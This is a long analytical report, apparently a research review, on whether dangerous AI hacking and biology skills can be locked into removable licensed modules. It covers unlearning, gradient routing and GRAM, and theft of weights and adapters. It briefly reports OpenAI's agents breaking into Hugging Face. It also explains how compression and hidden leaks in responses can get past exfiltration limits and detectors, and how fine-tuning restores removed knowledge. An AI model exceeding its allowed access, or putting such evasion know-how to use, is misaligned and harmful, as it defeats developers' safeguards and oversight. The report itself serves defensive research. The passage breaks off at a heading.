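GPT-6.2 Astra, the next general model, solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, down from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its earlier networks.

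*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that AISI tested these models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer can get. Testing them this way helps show where the skill is, because it comes close to providing the missing third score discussed earlier, from a model that no longer refuses but has had no specialist fine-tune. Astra could break into a well-defended network unaided, without any such fine-tune.

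On the main version of ExploitBench, noze reports 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol, far above their scores on the June–August version. If the June–August version uses recently discovered flaws, as its label suggests, the higher scores may partly reflect what the models had read about older ones. Knowledge of published flaws is content, and both models learned it without a specialist add-on.

OpenAI's risk ratings follow the same order. The company rated GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for hacking, the same as the Sol model beneath it. OpenAI (2026) then rated Astra "Critical", the top level, which none of its earlier models had reached, and said that Astra could find previously unknown flaws if it had the right tools and access. Astra is a general model, yet it had a higher rating than the previous generation's specialist. OpenAI sold it, with safeguards, to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers.

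### Anthropic's restricted and general versions

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in the model's ability to hack, it gave access only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use. Fable 5 is a model of the same class, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

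A customer of Fable 5 can therefore ask two questions and get answers from two different models. Rerouting has an advantage over refusal because a user who disguises a dangerous request well enough to fool the weaker model still gets less skilled help. But a request that isn't rerouted gets the full ability of Fable 5.

Models of the same class can have different weights, and Anthropic may have trained Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differently. But Anthropic would have little reason to route hacking requests away from Fable 5 if that model couldn't fulfil them. The routing makes most sense if the general model has much of the skill and the safeguards control who can use it. According to Riley, Anthropic rebuilt its scheme for vetted security users in October around three levels of access, so it now sorts customers much as OpenAI does.

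### Did Anthropic train the skill into Mythos?

Mythos Preview was a real advance. AISI reported in April that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

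Anthropic said that it had not trained Mythos Preview for hacking, and that the skill came from improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The blogger Beren argued in April 2026 that targeted reinforcement learning better explains the jump in hacking skill. If Anthropic is right, any developer that trains a model to program well enough will also make it capable of hacking. But if targeted training is the cause, a developer could leave the security exercises out of the general model's training and use them only for a licensed fine-tune.

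A sudden jump doesn't by itself favour Beren's account, because small general improvements can produce one. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ends the attempt, it finishes with probability

p³²

At p = 95% that is about 20%, and at p = 99% it is about 70%. OpenAI reports almost exactly those rates, with GPT-5.5 finishing 2 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol finishing 7 of 10. The match is only an illustration, because real models can recover from mistakes and ten attempts are few. A model that became slightly more careful at everything could therefore look as though it had suddenly learned to break into networks.

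Epoch AI found more improvement in exploiting flaws than in discovering them, as would be expected from targeted training. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, while judging whether a reported flaw is new and serious often takes an expert. But writing an exploit can also take a long chain of dependent steps, so a general gain in reliability might show up there first. The finding is therefore consistent with both explanations.

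The fine-tunes offer some evidence against a large role for targeted training. In the gpt-oss study, training on 264 security exercises added almost nothing, and GPT-6 Cyber, a much more serious effort by OpenAI, was still broadly comparable to Astra. If security training were the main source of hacking skill, these attempts might have achieved more. But the base models may already have had such training. gpt-oss had, and a developer can put thousands of security exercises into a general model without calling it a cyber model. Hacking scores at OpenAI also rose quickly before it sold any specialised cyber models. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports a rise on security-competition exercises from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, that November. Either better coding or practice on similar exercises would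 explain this rise.

The cleanest test would follow the design of *Deep Ignorance*. A developer would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training includes security exercises, then compare them. A small model would do, although the result might not carry over to frontier models. A simpler test would use programming tasks that are unrelated to security but take as many steps as hacking tasks. Anthropic's account would look much stronger if Mythos Preview were as far ahead of the trend on those tasks as it is on hacking. If it were ahead only on hacking, Beren's account would look much stronger.

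Anthropic could also publish how many security exercises it used to train Mythos Preview and what it rewarded in them. These details would matter because general programming training overlaps with targeted training in hacking. Finding an input that makes a program crash is both ordinary debugging and an early step in many attacks. A developer that rewarded a model for thousands of such tasks could truthfully say it had trained a better programmer, while a critic could call the same training targeted.

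General improvement probably explains more of the jump than Beren allows, but this conclusion is tentative without the training records. Either way, the skill is now in the weights of Mythos Preview itself, and there is no known add-on that Anthropic could remove to get a safe version. The dispute matters for how developers train later models.

### Finding a flaw to fix it and finding it to use it

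Defenders and attackers begin in the same way. They read the code, look for a mistaken assumption, and try to make the program fail to confirm that the mistake is real. Both also have to work out how much damage the flaw could do, the defender to decide what to repair first and the attacker to decide whether it is worth using. Their work differs only after this, when the defender changes the code and checks that the failure is gone, and the attacker uses the flaw against someone else's system.

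OpenAI's tests show how far the skills of attack and defence overlap. To measure whether a model could find new flaws, OpenAI asked for a written report and a working demonstration of the greatest possible impact. Maintainers have good reason to want both, because a report without a demonstration may be a false alarm, so a model that could not produce the demonstration would be a worse defender.

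This overlap is why restrictions on general models also obstruct legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. Filtering training data would cause a similar problem, because removing everything that helps a model find mistakes in code would also make it bad at programming. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, lost very little general knowledge when their training data left out the terms for dangerous pathogens.

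The later stages look easier to separate. Epoch AI found that exploitation and discovery had advanced at different rates, and GPT-5.6-Cyber got better at turning known flaws into exploits but worse at finding and reporting flaws. So a fine-tune can hold some extra skill at exploitation. That skill would add to what the general model can already do, though, and Astra's results on Zero Energy suggest that the general model's own skill is now enough to be dangerous.

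The main difference between repair and attack is permission, and a model can't determine from code alone whether the person asking has it. A penetration tester and a criminal can send the same request, so companies try to establish who the customer is. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and, by default, accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. According to Shao, Google offers vetted defenders its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, with the cyber guardrails removed.

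## Can a model be built so that a dangerous skill sits only in a removable module?

OpenAI's specialist cyber models added little because the general models they were built on already had most of the skill. Ordinary training makes this likely, since each passage in the training data can change every weight. To confine a skill to a removable module, a developer must either remove it from a finished model or control which weights learn it during training.

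### Removing a skill from a finished model

Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject. One method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training objective to make text on the subject less probable. Another, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupts the model's internal activity when a prompt is about the subject and preserves it otherwise. Both can greatly lower test scores on the subject, but the knowledge may still be in the model and just be harder to reach.

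Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning to all of these facts in Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned the model on 628 of them, and asked it about 157 others. Since the 628 facts couldn't teach the model the other 157, if the model could answer questions about the 157 again, the weights must have held those answers all along.

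For facts from pretraining, the model regained at least 88% of the accuracy of a model that had never gone through unlearning, with every unlearning method that left general performance mostly intact. Guessing accounts for part of that figure because the questions were multiple choice. If the model without unlearning scored 70% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be about 62%, which is still about four-fifths of its advantage over the 25% expected from guessing.

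The fine-tuning seems to have undone a general tendency to withhold information, much as a few demonstrations unlocked the password-locked models. Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looked more robust when they taught the model the facts in a separate fine-tuning phase. Tests that teach a model facts and then remove them may therefore make an unlearning method look more robust than it is.

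### Choosing which weights learn

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to control where a network stores what it learns during training. After each prediction, the training algorithm works backwards through the network to calculate a correction to every weight. Gradient routing multiplies these corrections by numbers that the developer chooses, usually 1 or 0. Corrections from ordinary text go through as usual, but when the text is about a sensitive subject, a 0 blocks corrections to the general weights, so only a designated region learns. The developer can delete that region after training.

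The method also captured material that nobody had labelled. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single internal channel, but the words most closely associated with that channel afterwards also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption: once part of the network becomes useful for predicting a subject, it also helps predict related text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

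The researchers then tried the method on virology, in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, by routing 20 words such as "virus" and "RNA" to a small region. Deleting the region damaged the model's predictions of general text about as much as its predictions of hazardous biology. The removal became selective only after a little further training, which repaired most of the general damage. Even after the researchers also tried to restore the virology with two documents, the loss on hazardous biology was 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on general text.

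Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced that damage by switching off the removable region whenever the model trained on text they were confident was general, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the removable subject, and then measured how much biology text an attacker would need to restore the skill to its original level. It took 13 million tokens after RMU and 92 million after deleting the region. Models that had never seen the biology articles needed about as much, 85 to 92 million. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%.

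### How GRAM works

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects in one training run, with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Most of its authors work at AE Studio, a technology company that collaborated with Anthropic on the project.

Each layer of a language model contains a block of artificial neurons that holds most of the layer's weights. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds one much smaller block, a module, for each sensitive subject. The layer adds up their outputs:

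output = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_N E_N(x)

Here x is the input, E₁ is the core block, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

What runs and what learns depends on the text in each batch:

- On general text, the core runs and learns. In a set share of these batches (20% in the main experiment), one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core gets used to working with or without it.
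- On text about a sensitive subject, the core runs together with that subject's module. The module always learns, while the core learns from only some of the batches (half in the main experiment). The other modules neither run nor learn.

In the main experiment, the general weights were frozen only half the time while the model learned from virology text, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes them as frozen. The general weights therefore learned from some of the sensitive material, but always with the module running, and the module could do much of the predicting for that text.

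To remove a subject, the operator sets m to 0 for that subject's module. The module then contributes nothing, and the rest of the network runs as before. A company that runs the model on its own servers could do this separately for each customer, while a developer who publishes the weights could delete the module from the file. Roland and colleagues also tried values between 0 and 1. As they raised m, performance on the module's subject rose smoothly and general performance stayed the same.

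#### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure what remains of a skill by asking how long an ordinary model, trained on all the data, took to get equally good at it. They record that reference model's loss on each subject throughout its training and fit a curve L(s), which gives the loss after s steps. The compute ratio of another model is then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(other model's final loss) / L⁻¹(reference model's final loss)

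where L⁻¹ turns a loss back into a number of steps. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts the subject as well as the fully trained reference model does.

Suppose the reference model trains for 20,000 steps and its loss on virology after s steps is 10 × s^(−0.1). It finishes with a loss of 3.71. Another model, with its virology module off, has a loss of 3.98. The reference model reached 3.98 at step 10,000, so the compute ratio is 10,000 / 20,000, or 0.5.

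In this example, a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a loss only 7% higher than the reference model's, so it shouldn't be read as half the skill. The reference model had read half of its virology papers by step 10,000, so a model that matches it at that step knows a lot about virology. A model that has read no virology will still score above zero, because general text teaches it a good deal about scientific English.

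Roland and colleagues measured this ratio in small models trained on children's stories, varying how often the core learned from text on the removable topics. When the core never learned from that text, the ratio on topics whose modules were off was 0.69. When it always did, the ratio was 0.89, and a little fine-tuning raised it to 0.97. Performance on topics whose modules were on also improved, from 0.88 to 1.04. A developer therefore has to give up some quality in the licensed version to remove more of the sensitive skill from the public one.

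### The test on real subjects

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general training data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Another 160 million tokens were split about evenly among virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each subject's module had 49.2 million parameters, about 6% of the model's size.

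For comparison, the researchers trained five filtered models from scratch, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one subject each. The GRAM model needed only one training run and could be set up in the same five ways. In each setup, it performed about as well as the corresponding filtered model on general text and on any subject it was meant to keep, and about as badly on the subjects it was meant to lack.

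They then tried to restore the missing subjects by fine-tuning each model on 512 passages (about 0.5 million tokens) from each subject, making up to 200 passes through the text and keeping the best result. GRAM withstood this about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text, lost most of its effect.

The version with children's stories, which used 26-million-parameter models and four removable topics, has exact figures for the same comparison:

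| Compute ratio | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models also improved after fine-tuning, from 0.78 to 0.87. They had no hidden knowledge of the topics to recover, so this gain came from what they learned during fine-tuning. MaxEnt reached 0.98 after the same fine-tuning, and the gap between it and the filtered models is the best sign that it had left knowledge in the weights. GRAM shows no such gap.

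In one example, the prompt described a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With its module for alien stories on, the GRAM model wrote that he found a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, the model still wrote a story, but the boy found tiny robots working in the fields instead.

### An ordinary adapter did about as well

The adapter results are the most useful part of this comparison for anyone planning a licensed add-on. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text only, froze it, and then trained one LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject, with as many parameters as a GRAM module. At 800 million parameters, this setup kept and removed subjects about as well as GRAM did, and it withstood the same fine-tuning. Its performance was also close to that of filtering at every size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

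These adapters were ordinary, and they differed from the add-ons in earlier sections because their base model had not been trained on the sensitive material. Removing an adapter leaves exactly the base model, so this eliminates the virology knowledge only if the base model never learned it. Where a skill sits therefore depends mainly on the base model's training data, which nobody can determine by examining the adapter.

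Another experiment supports this. In models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, and also replaced the ordinary adapters with small blocks of neurons like GRAM's. The results depended much more on the training procedure than on the type of module.

A developer could therefore use widely available tools to make a removable virology add-on, provided they first filtered virology out of the base model's pretraining data. Confining new virology training to an adapter on one of today's general models would not give the same protection.

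Each subject in the experiment had only about 40 million tokens of text, which suited adapters because they tend to fall behind full fine-tuning when there is much more to learn. The adapters in the stories experiment had a weaker base model, which scored 0.84 on general stories, compared with 0.94 for GRAM. This is probably because all the methods had the same computing budget and training the adapters used part of it.

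Adapters did clearly worse than GRAM's modules when the researchers switched on several at once, as a biosecurity laboratory might if it needed both virology and specialised code. With all four GRAM modules on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, but switching on all four adapters lowered performance in every category. Training the adapters separately may not explain the drop, since GRAM's modules had never all run together in training either. Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM does better.

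A developer using adapters could train an extra adapter for each combination of subjects that customers need. Four subjects have 11 combinations of two or more, so this would be manageable, but the number roughly doubles with each new subject. GRAM produces all 16 configurations in a single training run. On children's stories, it still worked with 20 removable topics, although removal became somewhat less complete as the number of topics grew.

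### When the labels are incomplete

Filtering and GRAM both depend on a person or classifier recognising the sensitive text, and classifiers make many mistakes. According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the text it was meant to catch, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

Roland and colleagues tested the opposite error, unlabelled sensitive text, by removing half of all labels in a 400-million-parameter version of their experiment. Filtering and the adapter method treated unlabelled text as general, so their base models were trained on half of the sensitive papers. GRAM ran and updated the core and every module on unlabelled text. With all four subjects removed, filtering and adapters both had a compute ratio of 0.85 on those subjects, and GRAM had 0.60. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 versus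 0.99.

The likely explanation is absorption. The labelled papers had already made the virology module good at virology, so when the model trained on an unlabelled virology paper, that module contributed more to the predictions and learned more from the paper. Roland and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly.

The advantage may be smaller in practice. The researchers removed labels at random, so the labelled half looked just like the unlabelled half. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous detail in an article about farming, and the module might have learned nothing similar from labelled examples. The Wikipedia experiment offers some reassurance because it used a real classifier, and routing still struck a better balance between removing biology and keeping everything else than filtering did. The 0.60 score was also measured before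 any fine-tuning attack. The core had learned from the unlabelled papers too, so an attacker might recover more than that score suggests.

### What happens in larger models

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Larger models lacking a subject fell further behind the reference model on that subject, whether the researchers used filtering, adapters or GRAM. They suspect that a small model spends most of its training on general features of language, which it can learn from any text, while a larger model has already learned those, so more of its later improvement on virology has to come from virology texts.

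The compute ratio compares each model with a reference model of the same size, so it doesn't show how skilled the model is in absolute terms. Roland and colleagues point out in their summary of the work that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the skills they were supposed to lack. This absolute level matters more for misuse. A large model with its virology module deleted could be far worse at virology than its full version and still help an attacker more than a small model trained on all the data.

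Larger models also recovered less when the researchers fine-tuned them on the missing subject, but this attack was relatively weaker for them. It always used about 0.5 million tokens, which equalled about a fifth of the virology text in the full training data for the smallest models and about 0.2% for the largest. Some of the apparent gain in resistance must come from this difference. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so the trend is less certain at those sizes.

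### Adding or moving parts in a finished model

GRAM requires pretraining from scratch, so developers can't apply it to a finished model. Two teams have instead worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory try to move hazardous knowledge out of a finished model's existing experts and into new ones. They find the experts that are active more often on hazardous text than on general text, copy them, and weaken the originals. During further training, only the new experts learn from hazardous text, and only the old ones run on general text, so the old experts gradually lose the hazardous knowledge. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the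 remaining model.

Removing the new experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, lowered its score on WMDP-Bio, the test of threat-related biology used in *Deep Ignorance*, by 48.4 points and changed its general knowledge score by less than 3. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, the reduced model's WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best unlearning method tested, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

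These results come from much larger models than GRAM's, and they measure answers to questions. They mainly show that a developer can finish training its own model without undoing the separation, and are weaker evidence about attackers than they seem. In the procedure that Jin and colleagues describe, the developer reattaches the hazardous experts before this fine-tuning and removes them again afterwards, so the experts can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. An attacker who downloads the reduced model doesn't have those experts and would train the remaining weights directly.

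Huang and Singh (2026) had a narrower goal in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*. They froze Qwen3-30B-A3B, added 16 private experts to each of two layers, and trained only those experts to use software tools. The system checks a customer's authorisation before the router chooses any experts, so nothing in the prompt can affect the decision. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases that called for refusing access, which included deliberate attempts to fool the system.

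This protects the added weights, but Huang and Singh state that it doesn't erase what the public part of the model can do. The public model already scored 50.7% on one test of tool use, and the private experts raised that to 72.0%. If tool use were a dangerous skill, even perfect protection of the private experts would have withheld only that improvement. An adapter of the same size reached 70.7%. On a harder test that the researchers kept sealed until the end, the private experts made almost no difference.

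### A secret key to published weights

A developer might also publish all of a model's weights and withhold only a key that unlocks some of its skills. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) built models of this kind with 180 million and 650 million parameters. Anyone can run the weights in their published order. The secret key lists pairs of components in different layers to swap, affecting about 5% of the weights, and the rearranged model has additional skills.

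Rearranging an existing model this way would ruin it, so the researchers pretrained both arrangements together. They then trained the swappable 5% on private material, in the keyed arrangement only, and penalised any change in the public model's behaviour. The smaller model learned 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key but none without it. The key takes up a few kilobytes, far less than an adapter that does the same job.

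El Feghali and colleagues attacked their model much as Deeb and Roger had attacked unlearning. They fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies and asked about the other half. Even after 100 passes, the model recalled none of the other half. Knowing 90% of the key was almost no help to an attacker either. The model resisted attack much better than the password-locked models did, but the researchers had added the biographies by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such facts can make a method look more robust than it is. The private training also left traces that partly reveal which weights the key moves, and there is no mathematical proof that a cleverer search would fail.

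The key is better suited to private facts than to general skills. The larger model learned Spanish behind its key, but anyone with enough Spanish text could teach the public version Spanish without the key. The private material is also in every downloaded copy, so a leaked key would unlock all of them, and the developer could not recall them.

### Which skills could be separated

Some dangerous skills overlap too much with useful ones for any of these methods to separate them. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers about security, networks and operating systems, while the core was trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Removing the module makes the model worse at predicting security papers, but the general programming ability that hacking relies on would stay in the core. Even in biology, where exact facts matter more, Cloud and colleagues note that general knowledge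 of the subject includes much of the knowledge behind biological weapons.

The GRAM experiments also don't show what a person could do with the model after a module is removed. The compute ratio is based on how well a model predicts text, averaged over whole subjects. When Roland and colleagues looked at individual words, they found that removing a module mostly hurt the prediction of specialist terms such as "fission" and "viral", which suggests that the method removes the right kind of knowledge. But an average can miss the one step that an attacker lacks, as with EDL. Measuring what a person could do would require testing the model on questions or tasks, and models of 800 million parameters are too weak to handle most of the dangerous ones.

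The simulated attacker was also weak. *Deep Ignorance* tested an attack with 305 million tokens, about 600 times as many, and Roland and colleagues expect that much more data or computing power would partly restore the skill even in filtered models. Resistance looked weaker still in Glarou and Jaggi's test, where a filtered 1-billion-parameter model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Even their suppression method raised that figure only to about 2.1 million tokens. Their test was easier to pass, however, because the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, so some of what the fine-tuning taught was probably the style of a research paper. Roland and colleagues had put ordinary scientific papers in the general data to avoid this problem. The two results still show how much a claim of resistance depends on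 the test.

As with filtering, an attacker could also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. On the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, someone asked whether removal would still help once models can learn a subject from a prompt or work it out for themselves. A reply argued that it would, because a company could notice someone feeding a model large amounts of virology, and because a model that has to read millions of tokens costs more to run than one that already knows the subject. The first reason applies only to models on a company's own servers, since nobody monitors the prompts when a model's weights are published.

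Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the rest of a commercial model's training would strengthen or weaken the separation in GRAM, because they tested models straight after pretraining, before any instruction training or reinforcement learning. A long run of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, for example, could build hacking skill in the core even after pretraining had kept security papers out of it. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure that it ever will.

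## How easily could a small module be copied, stolen or rebuilt?

Suppose a developer confines a dangerous skill to a removable module and licenses the module only to vetted customers. This restricts access to the skill only while nobody else can get the module or an equivalent. Someone without a licence could try to steal the file, send the module questions and imitate its answers, or train a replacement.

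### File sizes and copying times

Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes. A connection of 100 megabits a second, an ordinary speed for a home, carries 12.5 megabytes a second, so

time in seconds = parameters × 2 / 12,500,000

| File | Parameters | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest adapter that improved Qwen's mathematics to 91% | 13 | 26 bytes | 2 microseconds |
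| Rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model | 3 million | 6 MB | half a second |
| One GRAM module from the 800-million-parameter model | 49.2 million | 98 MB | 8 seconds |
| A small general model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 21 minutes |
| A leading general model | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 44 hours |

The 6 MB adapter would fit in an email attachment, and a person could write the 26 bytes on a slip of paper. Transfer times matter only to a thief who has to use a network. An employee who can plug in a portable drive could copy even the 2 TB model and carry it out.

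### Why limits on outgoing data favour large files

A company that runs a model for customers has to let text out of its servers, but text is tiny compared with the weights. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed using this difference by capping the total data that leaves the servers. Even an intruder who has taken them over completely may then be unable to get the weights out. Anthropic announced a first version of such limits in May 2025 and said the limits turn the size of the weights into a security advantage. The company's February 2026 risk report lists them among its main controls, as a way to make theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect.

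Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple formula for the thief's chances. If the defender has a probability p of noticing the theft on any given day, and the theft takes T days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − p)^T

In an invented example, a thief can copy out at most 1 GB a day, and the defender has a 1% chance of noticing each day. Stealing 2 TB takes 2,000 days, and the chance of finishing unnoticed is about one in 500 million. Stealing the 98 MB module takes less than two and a half hours, and the chance of finishing unnoticed is 99.9%. To make the theft of a 6 MB adapter last 2,000 days, the company would have to cut the limit to about 3 KB a day, a page or two of text, which is too little to serve customers.

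Large file size also protects weights less than it seems to. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could shrink large weights 16-fold or more with little loss of quality, which might cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. In the example, a 16-fold reduction raises the chance of stealing the 2 TB model from almost nothing to 28%.

A thief might hide stolen data in a model's responses, so companies can add a second defence by checking whether the model would really have produced them. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), such checks could stretch a two-day theft to more than a year, although they detect hidden data rather than block it. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that some very slow leaks, of a few hundredths of a bit per token, went undetected for 250 responses. It concludes that such checks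 may slow the theft of whole models enough but do not stop small secrets from getting out. At that rate, 250 responses of 1,000 tokens each would carry roughly a kilobyte, which is enough for a password or the 26-byte adapter but far too little for a 6 MB one. Checking responses might therefore protect ordinary adapters better than capping total traffic does, provided the thief has no other way to get the data out.

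In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) discuss the same weakness in research ideas. A valuable new training technique may be short enough to leak in an overheard phone call, so it lacks what they call a natural "size defense". They also point out that a thief can use stolen model weights at once, but a stolen technique is worth little without chips, data and skilled engineers. An adapter can have both weaknesses, because it may be nearly as easy to carry as an idea and is ready to use if the thief already has the base model.

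Some protections work equally well for files of any size. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, allows only pre-approved software on employees' computers, and blocks the copying of weights to storage outside its own systems. In February 2026 it said that it did not intend this security programme to stop state attackers with new hacking methods, or insiders with lasting access to the weights. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's internal systems block internet connections unless someone has approved them, and that parts of its infrastructure have no outside connection. A disconnected machine protects a 6 MB file from theft over the internet as well as it protects a 2 TB one. But a company that sells access to a module has to connect it to customers.

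### A small file usually has less worth stealing

The smallest add-ons are the hardest to guard, but they tend to contain the least. Keeping the 26-byte adapter secret would protect very little, because it drew on mathematics that the base model already had, and anyone with that model and a set of problems with answers could train another.

There are two exceptions, both discussed earlier. A few bytes could supply the one detail that a base model lacks. El Feghali and colleagues' secret key, which is a few kilobytes long, unlocks private skills already in every published copy of the weights.

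A module that holds a whole body of knowledge has to be larger, but it may not have to be very large. Each sensitive subject in the main GRAM experiment had about 40 million tokens of text. Thinking Machines estimates that memorising text takes at most 1 bit per token, so memorising all of it would take at most about 5 MB, a twentieth of the module's file size. The knowledge could therefore be small enough to email, even when the developer has made the module much larger.

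Modules for leading models could be much bigger. A module one-tenth the size of a model's trillion-parameter main layers would have 100 billion parameters and take up 200 GB. Copying it at 100 megabits a second would take about four and a half hours. Under the invented limit of 1 GB a day, it would take 200 days, and the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed would be 13%. Limits on outgoing data would be useful again, but if the thief could shrink the module to one-sixteenth of its size, the chance would rise to 88%. Padding a module with useless parameters wouldn't solve this, because a thief who could identify the padding would leave it behind.

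### What a thief still needs

A stolen adapter is useless by itself. It needs its base model to work fully, though it may work partly with a closely related model, such as a later fine-tune. A GRAM module likewise works only with the core it was trained alongside. The value of a stolen file therefore depends on who has the model it was trained with.

| Base model | What the stolen adapter is worth | What the developer can still do |
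|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone who gets the adapter can use it at once | Almost nothing, since nobody can recall either file |
| Closed | Useless unless the thief also gets the base model, or can run the adapter on the developer's servers | Protect the base model, or replace both files |
| Leaked | Anyone with the leaked base model can use it | Move customers to a new base model, with adapters that don't fit the old one |

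If the base model is closed, a thief has to steal its 2 TB as well as the 6 MB adapter, so the base model's size also protects the adapter. But the purpose of a licensed add-on was to let the base model circulate freely. Once the base model is published, a thief needs to steal only the 6 MB adapter to have a working copy.

A leaked base model is somewhat better for the developer than an open one, because fewer people may have it and using it may be illegal. This advantage can disappear quickly. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

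Moving to a new base model only limits future losses. The thief can keep using the old adapter with the old base model for as long as the skill is useful. For hacking, that might be a year or two, until defenders have repaired the flaws the old model can find. A method for making a pathogen would stay dangerous much longer.

#### Known incidents

Small add-ons have leaked too. In October 2022, intruders took files from NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, and posted them online. The files included its image models and several small add-on networks that steered those models towards particular styles. The add-ons were not dangerous, but other people could run them because the image models had leaked too.

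Thefts of adapters may be hard to notice. The transfer is too small to stand out, and a thief can merge the adapter into the base model so that there is no separate file to find. A leaked adapter would also blend in easily, since people often share adapters openly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes this sharing as commonplace and warns that someone can publish an adapter with a hidden malicious behaviour built in. Anyone who gets a stolen adapter from a stranger takes the same risk.

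Sites that host adapters are also targets. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, called the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026).

Unauthorised users may not need a copy of the file. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that Anthropic discovered in April 2026. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was then running without the filters that block dangerous biology. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Anthropic closed it the day it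 found out, and nobody took any weights. Stolen weights would have been much harder to deal with, because Anthropic could not have cut off access to a copy on someone else's machine.

### Imitating a module by asking it questions

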